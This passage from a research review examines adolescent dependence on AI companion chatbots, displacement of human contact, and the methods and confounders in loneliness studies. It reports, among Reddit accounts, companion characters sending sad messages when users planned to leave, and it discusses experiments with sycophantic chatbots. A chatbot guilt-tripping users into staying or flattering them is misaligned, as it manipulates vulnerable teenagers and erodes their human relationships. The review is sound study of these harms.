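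The scales also don't fully match what people mean when they call themselves dependent. In Milton and colleagues' survey, 74 of the 290 young adults agreed that they were dependent on AI chatbots, yet their overall scores on the dependence scales were on the "disagree" side. Their median answer to "I rely too much on AI chatbots" was 2 on a four-point scale, and their median answer to a statement about emotional dependence was 1 on a five-point scale, the lowest possible.

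People who felt more dependent still tended to score higher on the scales, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.50 for the emotional dependence items that Milton and colleagues report. The scores put people in roughly the right order, but many people who thought they had a problem scored low.

The participants' accounts explain much of the gap. They associated dependence with constant use, saving effort, and handing over their learning and decisions to AI. Some worried that their coding or critical thinking was getting worse. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for companionship, so the survey is mainly evidence about reliance on AI for tasks. A few described something closer to emotional dependence, including one who felt they had to talk to a chatbot to get over strong anxiety. Nobody has shown that 14-year-olds use the word "dependent" the same way these young adults do.

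### What teenagers describe on Reddit

Teenagers' own accounts are more vivid than the scales but much harder to count. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026) examines 318 posts from a Reddit forum about Character.AI by users who gave their ages as 13 to 17. The Drexel University team searched for words such as "addict", "attach" and "quit", used a language model to pick out posts by teenagers, and checked the selection by hand. One researcher coded the posts using Griffiths's six components.

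The most common theme was conflict, found in 60 posts (19%), in which teenagers were frustrated with their own use, often because they wanted to stop and couldn't. In 43 posts (14%) they described strong bonds with characters, and in 24 (8%) they had lost touch with people or become more isolated. One teenager had stopped answering the friend who had introduced them to the app. Another reported 89 hours of screen time in a week, or nearly 13 hours a day.

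Some of the categories are debatable. Most of the posts classed as withdrawal (22) came from teenagers upset about app updates, while only five described thinking about the characters after quitting. A teenager who is angry about a new content filter may simply dislike the filter. The low counts also don't show that withdrawal is rare, because people who write a short post asking for help seldom list all their symptoms.

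The accounts of quitting are the most useful for separating dependence from heavy use. Fifteen posts described a relapse. In one, paraphrased by the researchers, a teenager wrote, "I've deleted the app countless times, but I always end up reinstalling it". The teenager reinstalled it when feeling low. This fits the definition of emotional dependence well, because the teenager used the app to manage low moods and repeatedly failed to give it up. In 36 posts, teenagers asked other Reddit users how to quit.

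Others stopped with less effort. In 18 posts, use fell after the teenager made friends, started a relationship or became busy with something else, and 17 described leaving because the filters had made the chatbot dull. Researchers can't tell from a single post whether a teenager who lost interest after finding company had been dependent and recovered as their life improved, or had used the chatbot for company without becoming dependent on it.

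In their larger collection of 3,930 posts from many forums, Namvarpour and colleagues found 1,730 about problems such as guilt, stigma, lost study time and loss of control, and 844 about emotional dependence and its effects on relationships and wellbeing. The two groups overlap. One user had a panic attack on waking up to find the site unavailable. Another kept paying for a subscription because losing access felt unbearable. A third did well in several hard classes but took no pleasure in it because they had been thinking about the chatbot during lessons, a problem that school grades would not have revealed.

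Some users felt responsible for a chatbot even though they knew it was artificial. One felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because doing so seemed to hurt the chatbot. Several characters had sent messages expressing sadness when the user planned to leave.

Neither the 318 posts nor the larger collection can show how common dependence is. The 318 posts came from only 291 accounts on a Character.AI forum with more than 2.5 million members, and a teenager who uses the app happily for half an hour has little reason to write about quitting. For the larger collection, the researchers instructed a language model to prioritise quotations about dependence, distress and difficulty stopping, so the share of posts on any of these themes partly reflects those instructions.

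The ages are uncertain too. In a check of 1,000 posts for the larger study, the reference labels agreed with about 95% of the model's teenage labels, but the model missed about a quarter of the posts it should have labelled as teenage. Nobody verified any poster's age, and an adult who mentions exams and strict parents could be mistaken for a 16-year-old.

The posts can still improve questionnaires, because they describe experiences that smartphone scales have no reason to include, such as guilt about neglecting an AI. HAABI already covers that guilt, and researchers could also ask adolescents directly whether they reinstall an app when they feel low, or what else calms them when the app is down.

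## What counts as displacement, and how it is measured

Displacement means that an adolescent has less human contact, or turns to people for support less often, than they would have without the AI. Nobody can observe what would have happened without it, and comparing this year with last year is a poor substitute. Contact can fall for an unrelated reason, as it did when Callum's cousin started working afternoons. It can also rise despite displacement. Mina, who is 13, started at a new school in August knowing nobody, and by December she was spending four hours a week with new friends. If she would have reached six hours without the AI companion she talks to every evening, the companion has displaced two.

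### Lost time, lost asking and lost practice

Lost time is the simplest form of displacement. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), an interview study of young adults with AI partners, reports that some spent more and more time with the AI, taking time away from their friends.

People can also stop asking each other for help while spending as much time together as before. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, had adult ChatGPT users in the United States give up AI for two weeks. Some reported asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues instead of using AI. Most participants used AI mainly for productivity, so AI can replace these requests for help even when people don't use it for companionship. If a boy asks a chatbot instead of his sister whether his text to a girl sounds odd, he saves his sister two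 minutes, but she doesn't learn that he likes someone.

The third loss is practice, and losing it can change what people expect of each other. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, asked 592 adults to discuss a personal problem with either a sycophantic chatbot, which affirmed their views, or a neutral one. Participants then imagined discussing the same problem with someone they would normally confide in. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected that being understood would take more effort (by 0.18 standard deviations) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (by 0.26). In a separate three-week experiment, the sycophantic chatbot lowered adults' satisfaction with their social lives but not the time they spent with people, so measuring only hours would have shown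 no displacement.

### Supplement and compensation

AI is a supplement if human contact stays the same or increases. A girl who rehearses an apology with a chatbot and then makes it to her friend has used AI as a supplement. Most of the adults in Manoli and colleagues' study saw their chatbots this way, and nearly all the Replika users said they would still prefer human relationships when circumstances allowed. But these are users' own judgements, and people may not notice that they have gradually stopped seeing friends.

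Compensation means turning to AI because human support is already lacking. It describes why someone started using AI, whereas displacement and supplement describe what happened to their human contact, so compensation can lead to either. A boy with no friends at his new school might start chatting with an AI character out of loneliness and later turn down a party to stay home and chat with it.

In *The adaptive ecological trap*, an interview study of adolescents, a girl in grade 9 said her parents might lecture her if she told them some of her secrets and worries. Telling a chatbot instead would displace a conversation with them only if she would otherwise have risked a lecture, and she may not know whether she would have.

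### The same argument about the internet

In the 1990s, researchers debated whether internet use displaced social contact. For *Internet paradox* (1998), Robert Kraut and colleagues followed 169 people in 73 households through their first one to two years online. Those who used the internet more came to talk less with their families, had smaller social circles and grew lonelier. The researchers called this a paradox because people used the internet largely to communicate.

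The effects mostly didn't last. *Internet Evolution and Social Impact* (Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues, 2001) followed up 208 people from the original sample after two to three years. Heavier use no longer predicted smaller social circles or increasing loneliness, though it still predicted more stress. One explanation is that few of the participants' friends and relatives were online in 1995, so time online was time away from them. By 1998 the number of Americans with internet access at home had more than quadrupled.

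Kiesler and colleagues also followed 446 people whose households had recently bought a computer or a television. Heavier internet users had slightly larger increases in face-to-face contact with friends and family (a coefficient of 0.09). Watching television was the only home activity that declined overall as people got online, and almost all of that decline was among adults. The researchers tried to run an experiment by giving half of the computer buyers free internet access, but within six months 84% of the other half had got online anyway, so the results have the usual limitations of panel studies.

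The benefits went mainly to people who were already sociable. Extraverts who used the internet more became less lonely, while introverts who did so became lonelier. Kiesler and colleagues called this pattern "rich get richer". The opposite prediction, that people short of company would gain the most, is called "social compensation". It concerns who benefits, not why they went online, since lonely people can turn to a technology for company and still end up lonelier.

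Valkenburg and Peter (2007), in *Online Communication and Adolescent Well-Being*, tested displacement on 1,210 Dutch adolescents aged 10 to 17, comparing it with "stimulation", the theory that online communication strengthens friendships. Both theories assume that more time with friends improves friendships and that better friendships make adolescents happier. They differ only on whether communicating online reduces or increases time with friends.

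In a survey by Valkenburg and Peter, adolescents who used instant messaging more also met their friends more often (coefficient 0.15). Each extra 21 hours of messaging a week went with an increase of about a quarter of a point on the nine-point scale for how often they met friends. The implied benefit to wellbeing was tiny, at less than 0.01 standard deviations. This comes from multiplying the links from messaging to time with friends (0.15), from time to friendship quality (0.32) and from quality to life satisfaction (0.16). Time in public chatrooms had no significant link with time with friends. Valkenburg and Peter attribute the difference to who adolescents were talking to, since 91% often or always used messaging to talk to existing friends, compared with 37% for chatrooms. But the survey was done only once, so it can't rule out that sociable teenagers message more.

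### When the machine is the conversation partner

Instant messaging could strengthen friendships because people used it to talk to their friends, whereas time spent chatting with an AI companion is not itself human contact. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of adult Character.AI users, adds that users' friends and relatives lose company too. If a girl talks to an AI companion instead of calling her cousin, the cousin loses the calls without ever having used AI. Researchers who compare users with non-users could miss this loss, or even count the cousin as evidence that non-users also have little contact.

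The recovery in the follow-up to *Internet paradox* is also a poor guide to the effects of AI companions. The internet became more useful for socializing as people's friends joined it. If all of a teenager's friends get AI companions, her own companion will not connect her to them, and her friends may have less time for her. AI companions can still supplement human contact, but only indirectly, for example by giving a shy boy the confidence to speak to a classmate.

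### Does an hour with AI cost an hour with people?

The argument that AI companionship harms adolescents through displacement depends on three premises. The first is that adolescents have limited time and attention. The second is that AI takes up some of the time and attention they would have given to people, not only what they would have spent on other screens or alone. The third is that the human contact they lose would have done them more good than the AI does.

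The first premise is hard to deny, but AI can also save time. Zhao and colleagues consider whether people might finish their work faster with AI and spend the time they save with others. In *From Efficiency to Meaning* (2026), a study of the role adolescents imagine for AI in health, participants valued it for creating time for activities they cared about. But this is what they expected, and students who finish their homework early may spend the extra time watching videos rather than with other people.

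The second premise is the weakest, because it depends on what each adolescent would otherwise be doing. Suppose Leila, who is 15, chats with an AI companion for an hour every evening. Without it, she would watch videos for 45 minutes and call a friend for 15. Over a week she spends seven hours with the AI but loses only 1.75 hours with her friend. If she would otherwise spend ten hours a week with friends, her time with them falls by 17.5%. Counting every hour with the chatbot as an hour taken from people would make her loss look four times as large as it is.

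Now suppose that, after talking it over with the companion, Leila accepts a Saturday invitation she would have declined and spends two hours at a friend's house. Her weekly contact changes by 2 − (7 × 0.25) = +0.25 hours, so the AI is a supplement if we count only hours. But if she used the phone calls to talk about her worries, and on Saturday she watched a film in a group of six, she has still lost something that total hours don't measure.

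The third premise is probably true on average, but the evidence for it is indirect. In Valkenburg and Peter's survey, adolescents who saw their friends more were somewhat more satisfied with their lives (0.13), though happy teenagers may also get more invitations. The premise is false for some adolescents. For example, a boy who spends less time with friends who humiliate him may be better off, even if he has only a chatbot instead.

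### What Ha and colleagues argue

Thao Ha, a psychologist at Arizona State University, and four co-authors argued in *The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health* in 2026 that AI companionship is a cause for concern among teenagers. The university's article *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* describes two risks they identified. "Relational displacement" occurs when adolescents substitute AI for conversations with other people. "Maladaptive relational learning" means developing unrealistic expectations of relationships. This is worse than missing practice with people, because an adolescent who gets used to instant, approving replies may conclude that good friends always reply at once and take their side.

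According to Disabled World's *AI Companions May Stunt How Teens Learn Relationships* (2026), the paper is a peer-reviewed commentary that draws on existing surveys and conversations with teenagers. The surveys show that AI use is common but do not show that it displaces anyone. The university's article says that 42% of adolescents have used chatbots for friendship-related purposes, but that figure includes students who only knew someone who had used AI for companionship.

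The teenagers' accounts are more relevant. They described seeking validation from a chatbot after an argument with a partner, and using AI for homework help instead of contacting classmates. These examples make it credible that some substitution happens, but they can't show how often, or whether the teenagers who used AI for homework would otherwise have messaged a classmate or left the question blank.

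The claims about development are arguments, not empirical findings. Ha and colleagues reason that adolescents who avoid difficult conversations miss chances to learn skills that protect against depression, anxiety and loneliness, and that unrealistic expectations could leave them more vulnerable to rejection and dating violence. *Artificial Intelligence Connectedness*, a theoretical paper, adds a vicious circle in which adolescents disappointed by real friends withdraw and rely on AI even more. An experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues offers some support for the idea that AI changes expectations, but the shift was small and was measured in adults immediately after one conversation. The vicious circle could be tested by checking whether adolescents' expectations of their friends change before they start seeing those friends less.

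Ha and colleagues accept that AI can help adolescents with little access to other support, including some who are disabled, LGBTQ or living in rural areas. Ha is recruiting 300 adolescents and their romantic partners for an 18-month study that will use data from their phones. The study should show much more than the commentary does about how digital interactions affect relationships, but it leaves out many of the most isolated teenagers because it only includes those with partners.

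### Measuring human contact

No measure of human contact captures all three losses, so the choice of measure partly determines what a study can find.

| Measure | What people report | Loss it can detect | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time diary | Everything they did in a day, and with whom | Time | Laborious, and a single day may be unusual |
| Repeated phone prompts | Recent contact, once or more a day | Time | People may ignore prompts when they are busy with friends |
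| Count of people contacted | How many people they met or spoke to | Time, roughly | A cashier counts as much as a best friend |
| Whom they ask first | Whether they would turn to a person or AI | Asking | What people say they would do may differ from what they do |
| Self-judged displacement | Whether AI has reduced their contact with people | Any of the three, in principle | People must guess what they would have done without AI |

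Diaries are useful for measuring displacement because each day's activities must add up to 24 hours. If a girl spends an hour more a day with a chatbot in March than in October, her diaries must show an hour less of something else, such as sleep, video or time with friends. Diaries show which activities shrank, but they can't on their own establish that the chatbot caused the change.

Prompts rely less on memory than a survey about a typical week. Zhao and colleagues asked participants in 11 daily surveys how many people they had interacted with and how long they had spent socialising. Researchers studying adolescents would need to separate school from free time, because a teenager who has dropped every friend may still speak to 30 people a day in lessons and corridors. A simple count could therefore miss almost complete social withdrawal.

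All of these measures need a baseline. Zhang and colleagues asked about in-person time with other people only in their follow-up survey, so they could link heavier companion use to less contact but could not tell whether anyone's contact had fallen.

Asking adolescents whom they would go to for help is the most direct way to measure whether a chatbot has replaced someone they used to ask, but adolescents often ask several people. *An Experimental and Qualitative Comparison of the Quality of Dating Advice* reports that 74% turn to friends and 69% to parents for help with romantic relationships, so many must turn to both. Naming a chatbot as well doesn't mean they have stopped asking anyone else. It would be more informative to ask whom they told about their last real problem, in what order, and whether they spoke to a person after the chatbot.

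Lost practice is the hardest form of displacement to measure. Ibrahim and colleagues' question about the effort of being understood measures expectations, but not whether someone has become worse at settling a quarrel. An adolescent's friends could probably judge that better than the adolescent.

### Asking users whether AI has displaced their friends

The easiest way to measure displacement is to ask users directly, but a Chinese study shows how this can go wrong. *Companion-oriented AI chatbot use and loneliness among Chinese emerging adults* (Xiao, 2026) surveyed 843 people aged 18 to 29 who had used a companion app in the previous three months. Seven items measured what Xiao calls "self-attributed offline social displacement". For one item, participants rated how far they agreed that they arranged fewer offline meetings because they often chatted with AI. Participants also reported separately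 how often they saw friends or family face to face.

Companion use had a correlation of 0.44 with self-attributed displacement, but only −0.11 with reported face-to-face contact. Squaring these correlations shows that companion use shares about 20% of its variation with self-attributed displacement and just over 1% with face-to-face contact. People who believed more strongly that AI had displaced their friends tended to see others only slightly less, with a correlation of −0.19.

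Part of the gap comes from the wording. Nobody can fully agree that they meet people less "because I often chat with AI" unless they often chat with AI, so heavy users will tend to score higher even if they have lost no contact. Xiao acknowledges this overlap and warns against treating the scores as evidence that AI objectively reduced anyone's contact. Loneliness may also affect the answers, since lonely people looking for a reason may blame the app. That would help explain why loneliness correlated at 0.36 with self-attributed displacement but only −0.09 with reported contact.

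The weak link with face-to-face contact doesn't rule out displacement either. Xiao asked about contact only once, using broad categories. A woman who used to see friends every day and now sees them four times a week has lost a lot of contact, but she may still see people more often than most of the sample. To detect her loss, researchers would have to ask about her contact at least twice, in questions that don't mention AI, and compare the change with changes among similar people who used AI less.

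## Why lonelier users do not prove that AI causes loneliness

Young people who use AI for companionship are, on average, lonelier than those who don't. Gallup found this among 15- to 22-year-olds, and smaller studies have found it among Danish high-school students and Chinese university students. AI companions may make people lonely, but loneliness may also lead people to AI (reverse causation), or a common cause such as bullying may lead to both loneliness and AI use. In the last two cases, users differed from non-users before they tried a chatbot, which researchers call selection.

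### How a harmless chatbot can look harmful

Suppose that 300 out of 1,000 adolescents are lonely and that AI has no effect on loneliness. Of the lonely adolescents, 40% use AI companions, compared with 20% of the other 700. There are then 120 lonely users and 140 users who aren't lonely, so 46% of the 260 users are lonely. Among the 740 non-users, 180 are lonely, or 24%. Loneliness is almost twice as common among users, even though the same 300 adolescents would be lonely without AI companions.

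Now suppose that lonely adolescents are no more likely than others to take up an AI companion. About 24% of the 1,000 are lonely to begin with, including 63 of the 260 who take one up. The companion then makes another 57 of its users lonely. A one-time survey would find 120 lonely users out of 260 and 180 lonely non-users out of 740, exactly as in the other case, even though AI harmed nobody there and 57 adolescents here.

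A common cause, such as bullying, can produce the gap in a different way. Suppose again that AI has no effect on loneliness, but that 200 of the 1,000 adolescents are bullied. Of these, 60% are lonely and 50% use a companion, while among the other 800 both figures are 20%. Overall, 35% of users and 25% of non-users are lonely. But the gap disappears when researchers compare users with non-users separately among bullied adolescents and among the rest. In the bullied group, 60% of both users and non-users are lonely, and in the other group, 20% of both are.

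This is called adjusting for bullying, and regression models do much the same for many variables at once. However, researchers can only adjust for what they have measured. If the questionnaire identified only half of the bullied adolescents, some of the gap would remain and could be mistaken for an effect of AI.

### What surveys of students have found

Arthur Bran Herbener and Malene Flensborg Damholdt surveyed 1,599 students at 15 Danish high schools, where most students are about 16 to 19. Dolan (2025) reports in *Do chatbots fill a social void?* that only 39 of them had used a chatbot for social or supportive conversation in the past month. These 39 were lonelier and felt less supported than students who didn't use chatbots and those who used them for practical purposes. With so few students in one group, the 95% interval for the gap would extend about 0.3 standard deviations in each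 direction.

The 39 were more likely to start such conversations when they felt lonely, were in a bad mood or needed to confide in someone. This suggests that loneliness often came first, at least within a given day. The conversations could still have made them lonelier afterwards.

A much larger study, by Kamilla Bonnesen and colleagues in *JAMA Pediatrics*, covered 39,761 students in grades 4 to 12 (roughly ages 9 to 18) in Ontario. According to the University of Ottawa, 21% had asked a chatbot for help with their feelings or advice about relationships. Of these students, 57.7% had emotional problems that reached a clinical threshold, compared with 29.2% of the others. Medical Dialogues gives the ratio as 1.98 (interval 1.91 to 2.04). After the researchers adjusted for demographics, loneliness, a sense of mattering to others and use of AI for school, such problems were still 26% more common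 among students who sought emotional support from AI.

Students who used AI more for schoolwork also had somewhat more emotional problems, even after adjustment. Few people worry that help with schoolwork replaces friends, so this link may reflect a common cause that affects AI use for both schoolwork and companionship, such as stress about grades or long hours on a phone. Relying on AI for schoolwork could also be stressful itself.

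Researchers often decide before collecting any data whether loneliness is a cause or an effect of AI companionship use. Lai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Depression and the use of conversational AI for companionship among college students*, surveyed 1,379 Chinese students aged 18 to 31 and treated loneliness as a cause. Xiao, who surveyed Chinese users aged 18 to 29, treated loneliness as an effect. Both relied on one-time questionnaires. The correlation between two answers is the same whichever one researchers call the cause, so neither study can rule out the other's explanation.

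Loneliness and chatbot use may each increase the other. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults, reports that feeling less socially connected predicted later increases in chatbot use. On a different measure, chatbot use also predicted later loneliness.

### Trouble at home and anxiety

An adolescent whose parents humiliate or ignore them may both be lonely and find a patient chatbot appealing. Yang and colleagues also asked their Chinese pupils (average age 14.6) four questions about emotional abuse and neglect. Pupils who reported more of it tended to be more emotionally dependent on AI, with a standardised coefficient of 0.207 after adjustment for age, gender and family background. The link is modest. Abuse and the background variables together accounted for only about 5% of the variation in dependence.

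The researchers then estimated how much of this link runs through anxiety. They multiplied the link between abuse and anxiety (0.360) by the link between anxiety and dependence among pupils with similar levels of abuse (0.095). The result is 0.034, or about 16% of the total. This calculation assumes that abuse leads to anxiety and anxiety leads to dependence. But the pupils answered all the questions in one sitting of about ten minutes, and the data could look the same if dependence on AI had made them anxious. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that anxious pupils might remember more harsh treatment.

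In the same figures, anxiety had a correlation of 0.166 with dependence on AI before any adjustment, but the coefficient fell to 0.095 once the researchers took abuse and family background into account. A survey that asked about anxiety and AI without asking about home would have made the link look much stronger.

### The Character.AI study

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom also shared their chat histories. Their paper, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. They measured well-being by combining six questions on life satisfaction, good moods, bad moods, loneliness, social support and belonging.

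People who used chatbots more intensively reported higher well-being (coefficient 0.27). But among people with similar intensity of use, those who gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots reported lower well-being than the rest (−0.48, interval −0.70 to −0.25). The paper describes these coefficients as standardised, but the model's intercept of 4.57 implies that well-being stayed on its original scale, so the gap is probably closer to a third of a standard deviation than to half.

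The gap was wider among people who told the chatbot more about themselves. At average self-disclosure, companionship users scored 0.28 lower than other users. At one standard deviation above average they scored 0.66 lower, and at one standard deviation below they scored 0.10 higher, which is practically no difference.

This pattern is based on a small group, since only 11.8% of the sample, or about 133 users, chose companionship as their main reason for using a chatbot. A larger group, 51%, used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe their chatbot. When Zhang and colleagues counted all of these as companionship users, well-being was still lower (−0.32), but it no longer depended significantly on self-disclosure or intensity.

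Opening up to a chatbot might harm people, or unhappy people might have more to open up about. The chat histories fit the second explanation at least as well. Among conversations with high self-disclosure, 60.8% dealt with emotional distress and 18.0% with suicidal thoughts, and people usually have such thoughts before they write about them. Zhang and colleagues themselves suggest that people with low well-being may be more likely to seek companionship from chatbots and use them intensively.

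A summary from Stanford (2026) described the findings less carefully, stating that people with few offline social ties "felt more lonely after" turning to chatbots for emotional support. But the survey measured well-being only once, so it could not show whether people became lonelier after using chatbots. The link between companionship use and well-being also did not clearly differ by network size (interaction 0.07, interval −0.14 to 0.28), although people with smaller networks were slightly more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship.

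For chatbot use in general, the coefficients imply that the link between intensive use and higher well-being was stronger for people with small networks (0.36) than for people with large ones (0.14). Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that heavy chatbot use may weaken the benefits of human company, but it is equally consistent with people with few friends gaining more from chatbots. The data are correlations, so neither interpretation is secure. *AI Companions Linked to Increased Loneliness and Poorer Well-Being* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an OECD database of AI incidents, nevertheless states that chatbot use "directly led to psychological harm". The results for general chatbot use point away from that headline, and the OECD notes that the database does not represent its official views.

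### Which prior differences matter most

For adolescents, the most important confounders (prior differences that can create or hide a link) are relationships, mental health and what their parents allow. The table compares the adjustments in four studies: the Ontario survey, Yang et al., Lai et al. and Zhang et al.

| Confounder | Why it could mislead | What the four studies did |
| --- | --- | --- |
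| Prior loneliness | Lonely adolescents may go looking for company | None measured it before AI use began; the Ontario study adjusted for current loneliness |
| Bullying | A chatbot may feel safer than classmates | No reported adjustment |
| Family conflict | Adolescents may confide in a chatbot because they can't confide at home | Yang and colleagues measured emotional abuse and neglect |
| Anxiety | Talking to people may feel risky | Yang and colleagues measured it |
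| Autism | Some autistic adolescents may be isolated and prefer predictable conversation | No reported adjustment |
| Other screen use | Long hours online may reduce contact and also lead to chatbots | No general measure; the Ontario study adjusted for school use of AI |
| Parental rules | Rules affect both phone use and time with friends | No reported adjustment |

Lai and colleagues adjusted their main estimates only for age. Zhang and colleagues accounted for age, gender, relationship status and how long people had used chatbots, but adults' answers provide little information about parental rules or school bullying. Yang and colleagues list loneliness, screen time and parental monitoring among the factors they could not adjust for.

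Confounders can also hide harm. Strict parents might ban both companion apps and evenings out, leaving some adolescents lonely even though they don't use AI. Their loneliness would raise the average for non-users, which could mask a real harm from AI when the two groups are compared.

### When adjusting hides a real effect

Adjusting for more variables doesn't always make an estimate more accurate. Suppose 400 of 1,000 adolescents start using AI companions, and beforehand they were no different from the other 600. The companions take up time the users would have spent with friends, so 50% of users now rarely see their friends, compared with 20% of non-users. Among adolescents who rarely see their friends, 50% are lonely, compared with 10% of those who see them often.

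| | Rarely see friends | Often see friends | Lonely overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 users | 100 of 200 lonely | 20 of 200 lonely | 120 (30%) |
| 600 non-users | 60 of 120 lonely | 48 of 480 lonely | 108 (18%) |

Suppose AI companions have raised loneliness among users by 12 percentage points by reducing their time with friends. A researcher who adjusts for time with friends would find users and non-users equally likely to be lonely, at 50% among those who rarely see their friends and 10% among the rest. The researcher would conclude that AI has no effect, because the adjustment removes the loss of contact through which AI made users lonely.

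The Ontario study adjusted its results for loneliness. That was right if loneliness leads students both to seek support from AI and to develop emotional problems. But if using AI makes students lonelier and the loneliness then harms their mental health, the adjustment removed part of that harm from the estimate. Both could be true of the same student, who might be lonely at 12, turn to a chatbot at 13 and be lonelier still at 14. A survey at 14 would record only the final level of loneliness.

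The unadjusted ratio was 1.98 and the adjusted ratio was 1.26, but the true effect could be lower than both, because adjusting for bullying as well might have reduced the ratio further.

The size of a person's social network is just as ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues' companionship coefficient is −0.22 in a model that includes network size, compared with −0.48 in one that doesn't. Some of that difference arises because the −0.22 model also leaves out intensity of use, since a model with self-disclosure but neither intensity nor network size gives −0.28. Any part due to network size could mean that isolated people choose AI companionship, or that AI companionship has led people to lose friends. To tell these apart, researchers need to ask adolescents about their friends and loneliness before they start using AI.

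### Errors in the answers and in the sample

Surveys usually rely on adolescents to remember how much they use AI. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth* (Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues, 2026) instead used records from a parental-monitoring app for children aged 4 to 17. Use of generative AI apps averaged 2.37 minutes a day, but the median was only 0.18 minutes, or about 11 seconds, and a small group exceeded 40 minutes. Hardly anyone could recall a daily average of 11 seconds, and a survey that sorts children into "daily" and "weekly" users may group very different amounts of use together.

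Screen-time records don't show whether a child was confiding in a chatbot or asking it about volcanoes. Families that install a monitoring app may also have stricter rules than most.

Random mistakes in reported use tend to make the link between use and loneliness look weaker. If the true correlation is 0.20, but only half of the variation in reported use reflects real differences, the correlation in a survey will be about 0.14. Mistakes that depend on loneliness are a more serious problem because they can exaggerate the link or create one where none exists. For example, lonely adolescents might remember more of their evenings with a chatbot because those evenings mattered more to them.

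Another problem arises when the same questionnaire measures both the supposed cause and the outcome. Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026), in *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, asked 666 Chinese adults how human-like their AI companion seemed and how dependent they were on it. Both sets of questions used the same seven-point agreement scale, and people who found the companion more human-like scored higher on dependence (coefficient 0.385). But some people tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content. If this habit accounted for 20% of the variation in each score, it would produce a correlation of 0.20 even if the scores were otherwise unrelated.

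The problem is probably smaller in Yang and colleagues' study. They estimated that a shared answering style accounted for about 3% of the variation in answers, which would create a correlation of only about 0.03. They assumed that the style affects every question equally, so their test could miss a bad mood that affects some answers more than others. A second source, such as a parent's report or a phone record, would be a better safeguard.

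Liu and colleagues recruited their participants from AI companion communities on the Chinese social media platforms Weibo and Xiaohongshu. Two thirds of the participants used AI mainly for role-play and virtual romance or for psychological support. Someone who tried a companion for a week and got bored is unlikely to belong to these communities, so the sample can't show what happens to typical users.

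Recruiting from fan communities can even reverse a result. Suppose that half of 1,000 companion users are heavy users and half are lonely, with no correlation between heavy use and loneliness. Everyone joins a fan forum except the 250 who are neither heavy users nor lonely. On the forum, 250 of the 500 heavy users are lonely, but so are all 250 light users, because the light users who weren't lonely didn't join. A survey of the forum would make heavy use appear to protect people from loneliness. Real forums don't select members this strictly, but a weaker version of the same process could still distort a survey.

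### What goes into the average

Many surveys measure AI use in general, which combines homework with companionship. In Lai and colleagues' data, depression correlated at 0.170 with companionship use and 0.023 with use for learning. For loneliness, the correlations were 0.190 and 0.092. Combining the two uses with equal weight would give a correlation with depression of about 0.12, roughly a third lower than for companionship alone.

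Even a survey question about friendly conversation can include students who used a chatbot for homework. In the Danish survey, 234 students said they had had "friend-like" conversations with a chatbot in the past month. Herbener and Damholdt read the students' descriptions of these conversations and found that most were practical, with only 39 students describing social or supportive ones. Had the researchers relied on the first answer, they would have wrongly counted about five in six of these students as companionship users.

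Combining studies does not remove selection bias present in the original studies. *General-Purpose LLM Chatbots as Informal Step-0 Support* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2025) pooled four one-time studies with 3,325 participants. The average coefficient between chatbot use and social connectedness, which included loneliness and perceived support, was −0.10. The interval ran from −0.75 to 0.55, which includes both large negative and large positive associations. The researchers estimated that 99.8% of the variation between results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any particular group.

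The direction of the link also seems to vary with age. In an online survey of nearly 3,300 people aged 18 to 74, described in *Relationship between use of AI conversation tools and loneliness discovered* (Bükow, 2025), those who regularly chatted with AI about everyday life were often lonelier, particularly men and younger people. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* reports that older adults in Guangzhou who used AI for companionship were less lonely than others. AI may be better company for older people, but those who have learned to use a chatbot may also be healthier, or have grandchildren who visit and set it up for them. Neither their lower loneliness nor the Danish students' higher loneliness therefore shows that chatbots caused the difference.

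## What studies that follow people over months have found

Studies that follow the same people over time can show whether loneliness or AI use increases first. Five published since 2024 have done this, over periods from four months to two years. Only one deals mainly with people under 18, and its data come from 2022.

### How the cross-lagged panel model works

Researchers often analyse such data with a cross-lagged panel model. For surveys in September and January, it consists of two equations:

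Loneliness in January = a × loneliness in September + b × AI use in September + error

AI use in January = c × AI use in September + d × loneliness in September + error

The coefficient b is positive if, among adolescents who were equally lonely in September, those who used AI companions more tend to be lonelier by January, as we would expect if AI use caused loneliness. Likewise, d is positive if, among those who used AI equally in September, the lonelier ones tend to use it more by January, which fits reverse causation. Both coefficients can be positive. The coefficients a and c measure how stable loneliness and AI use are over time.

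The model can also show an effect where none exists. Shy people may be both lonelier and heavier users of AI, year after year. A single survey measures their lasting loneliness imperfectly, because anyone can have an unusually good or bad week. Heavy AI use in September is therefore further evidence that someone is generally lonely, so it helps predict their loneliness in January even if AI has no effect on it.

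This false effect can be large. Suppose that half of the variation in AI use and half of the variation in loneliness come from lasting differences between people, and that the rest is random fluctuation. If the lasting parts correlate at 0.6, use and loneliness will correlate at 0.30, both within a survey and from one survey to the next. Loneliness in one survey will correlate at 0.50 with loneliness in the next. The model will then estimate b as (0.30 − 0.50 × 0.30) ÷ (1 − 0.30²), or about 0.16, even though neither affects the other.

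The random-intercept version of the model splits each survey score into the person's average across surveys and the deviation from that average. It applies the two equations only to the deviations, so it tests whether people who use AI more than is usual for them later become lonelier than is usual for them. In the example, it would correctly estimate an effect of zero. It needs at least three surveys, because two aren't enough to distinguish a lasting trait from a change that persisted.

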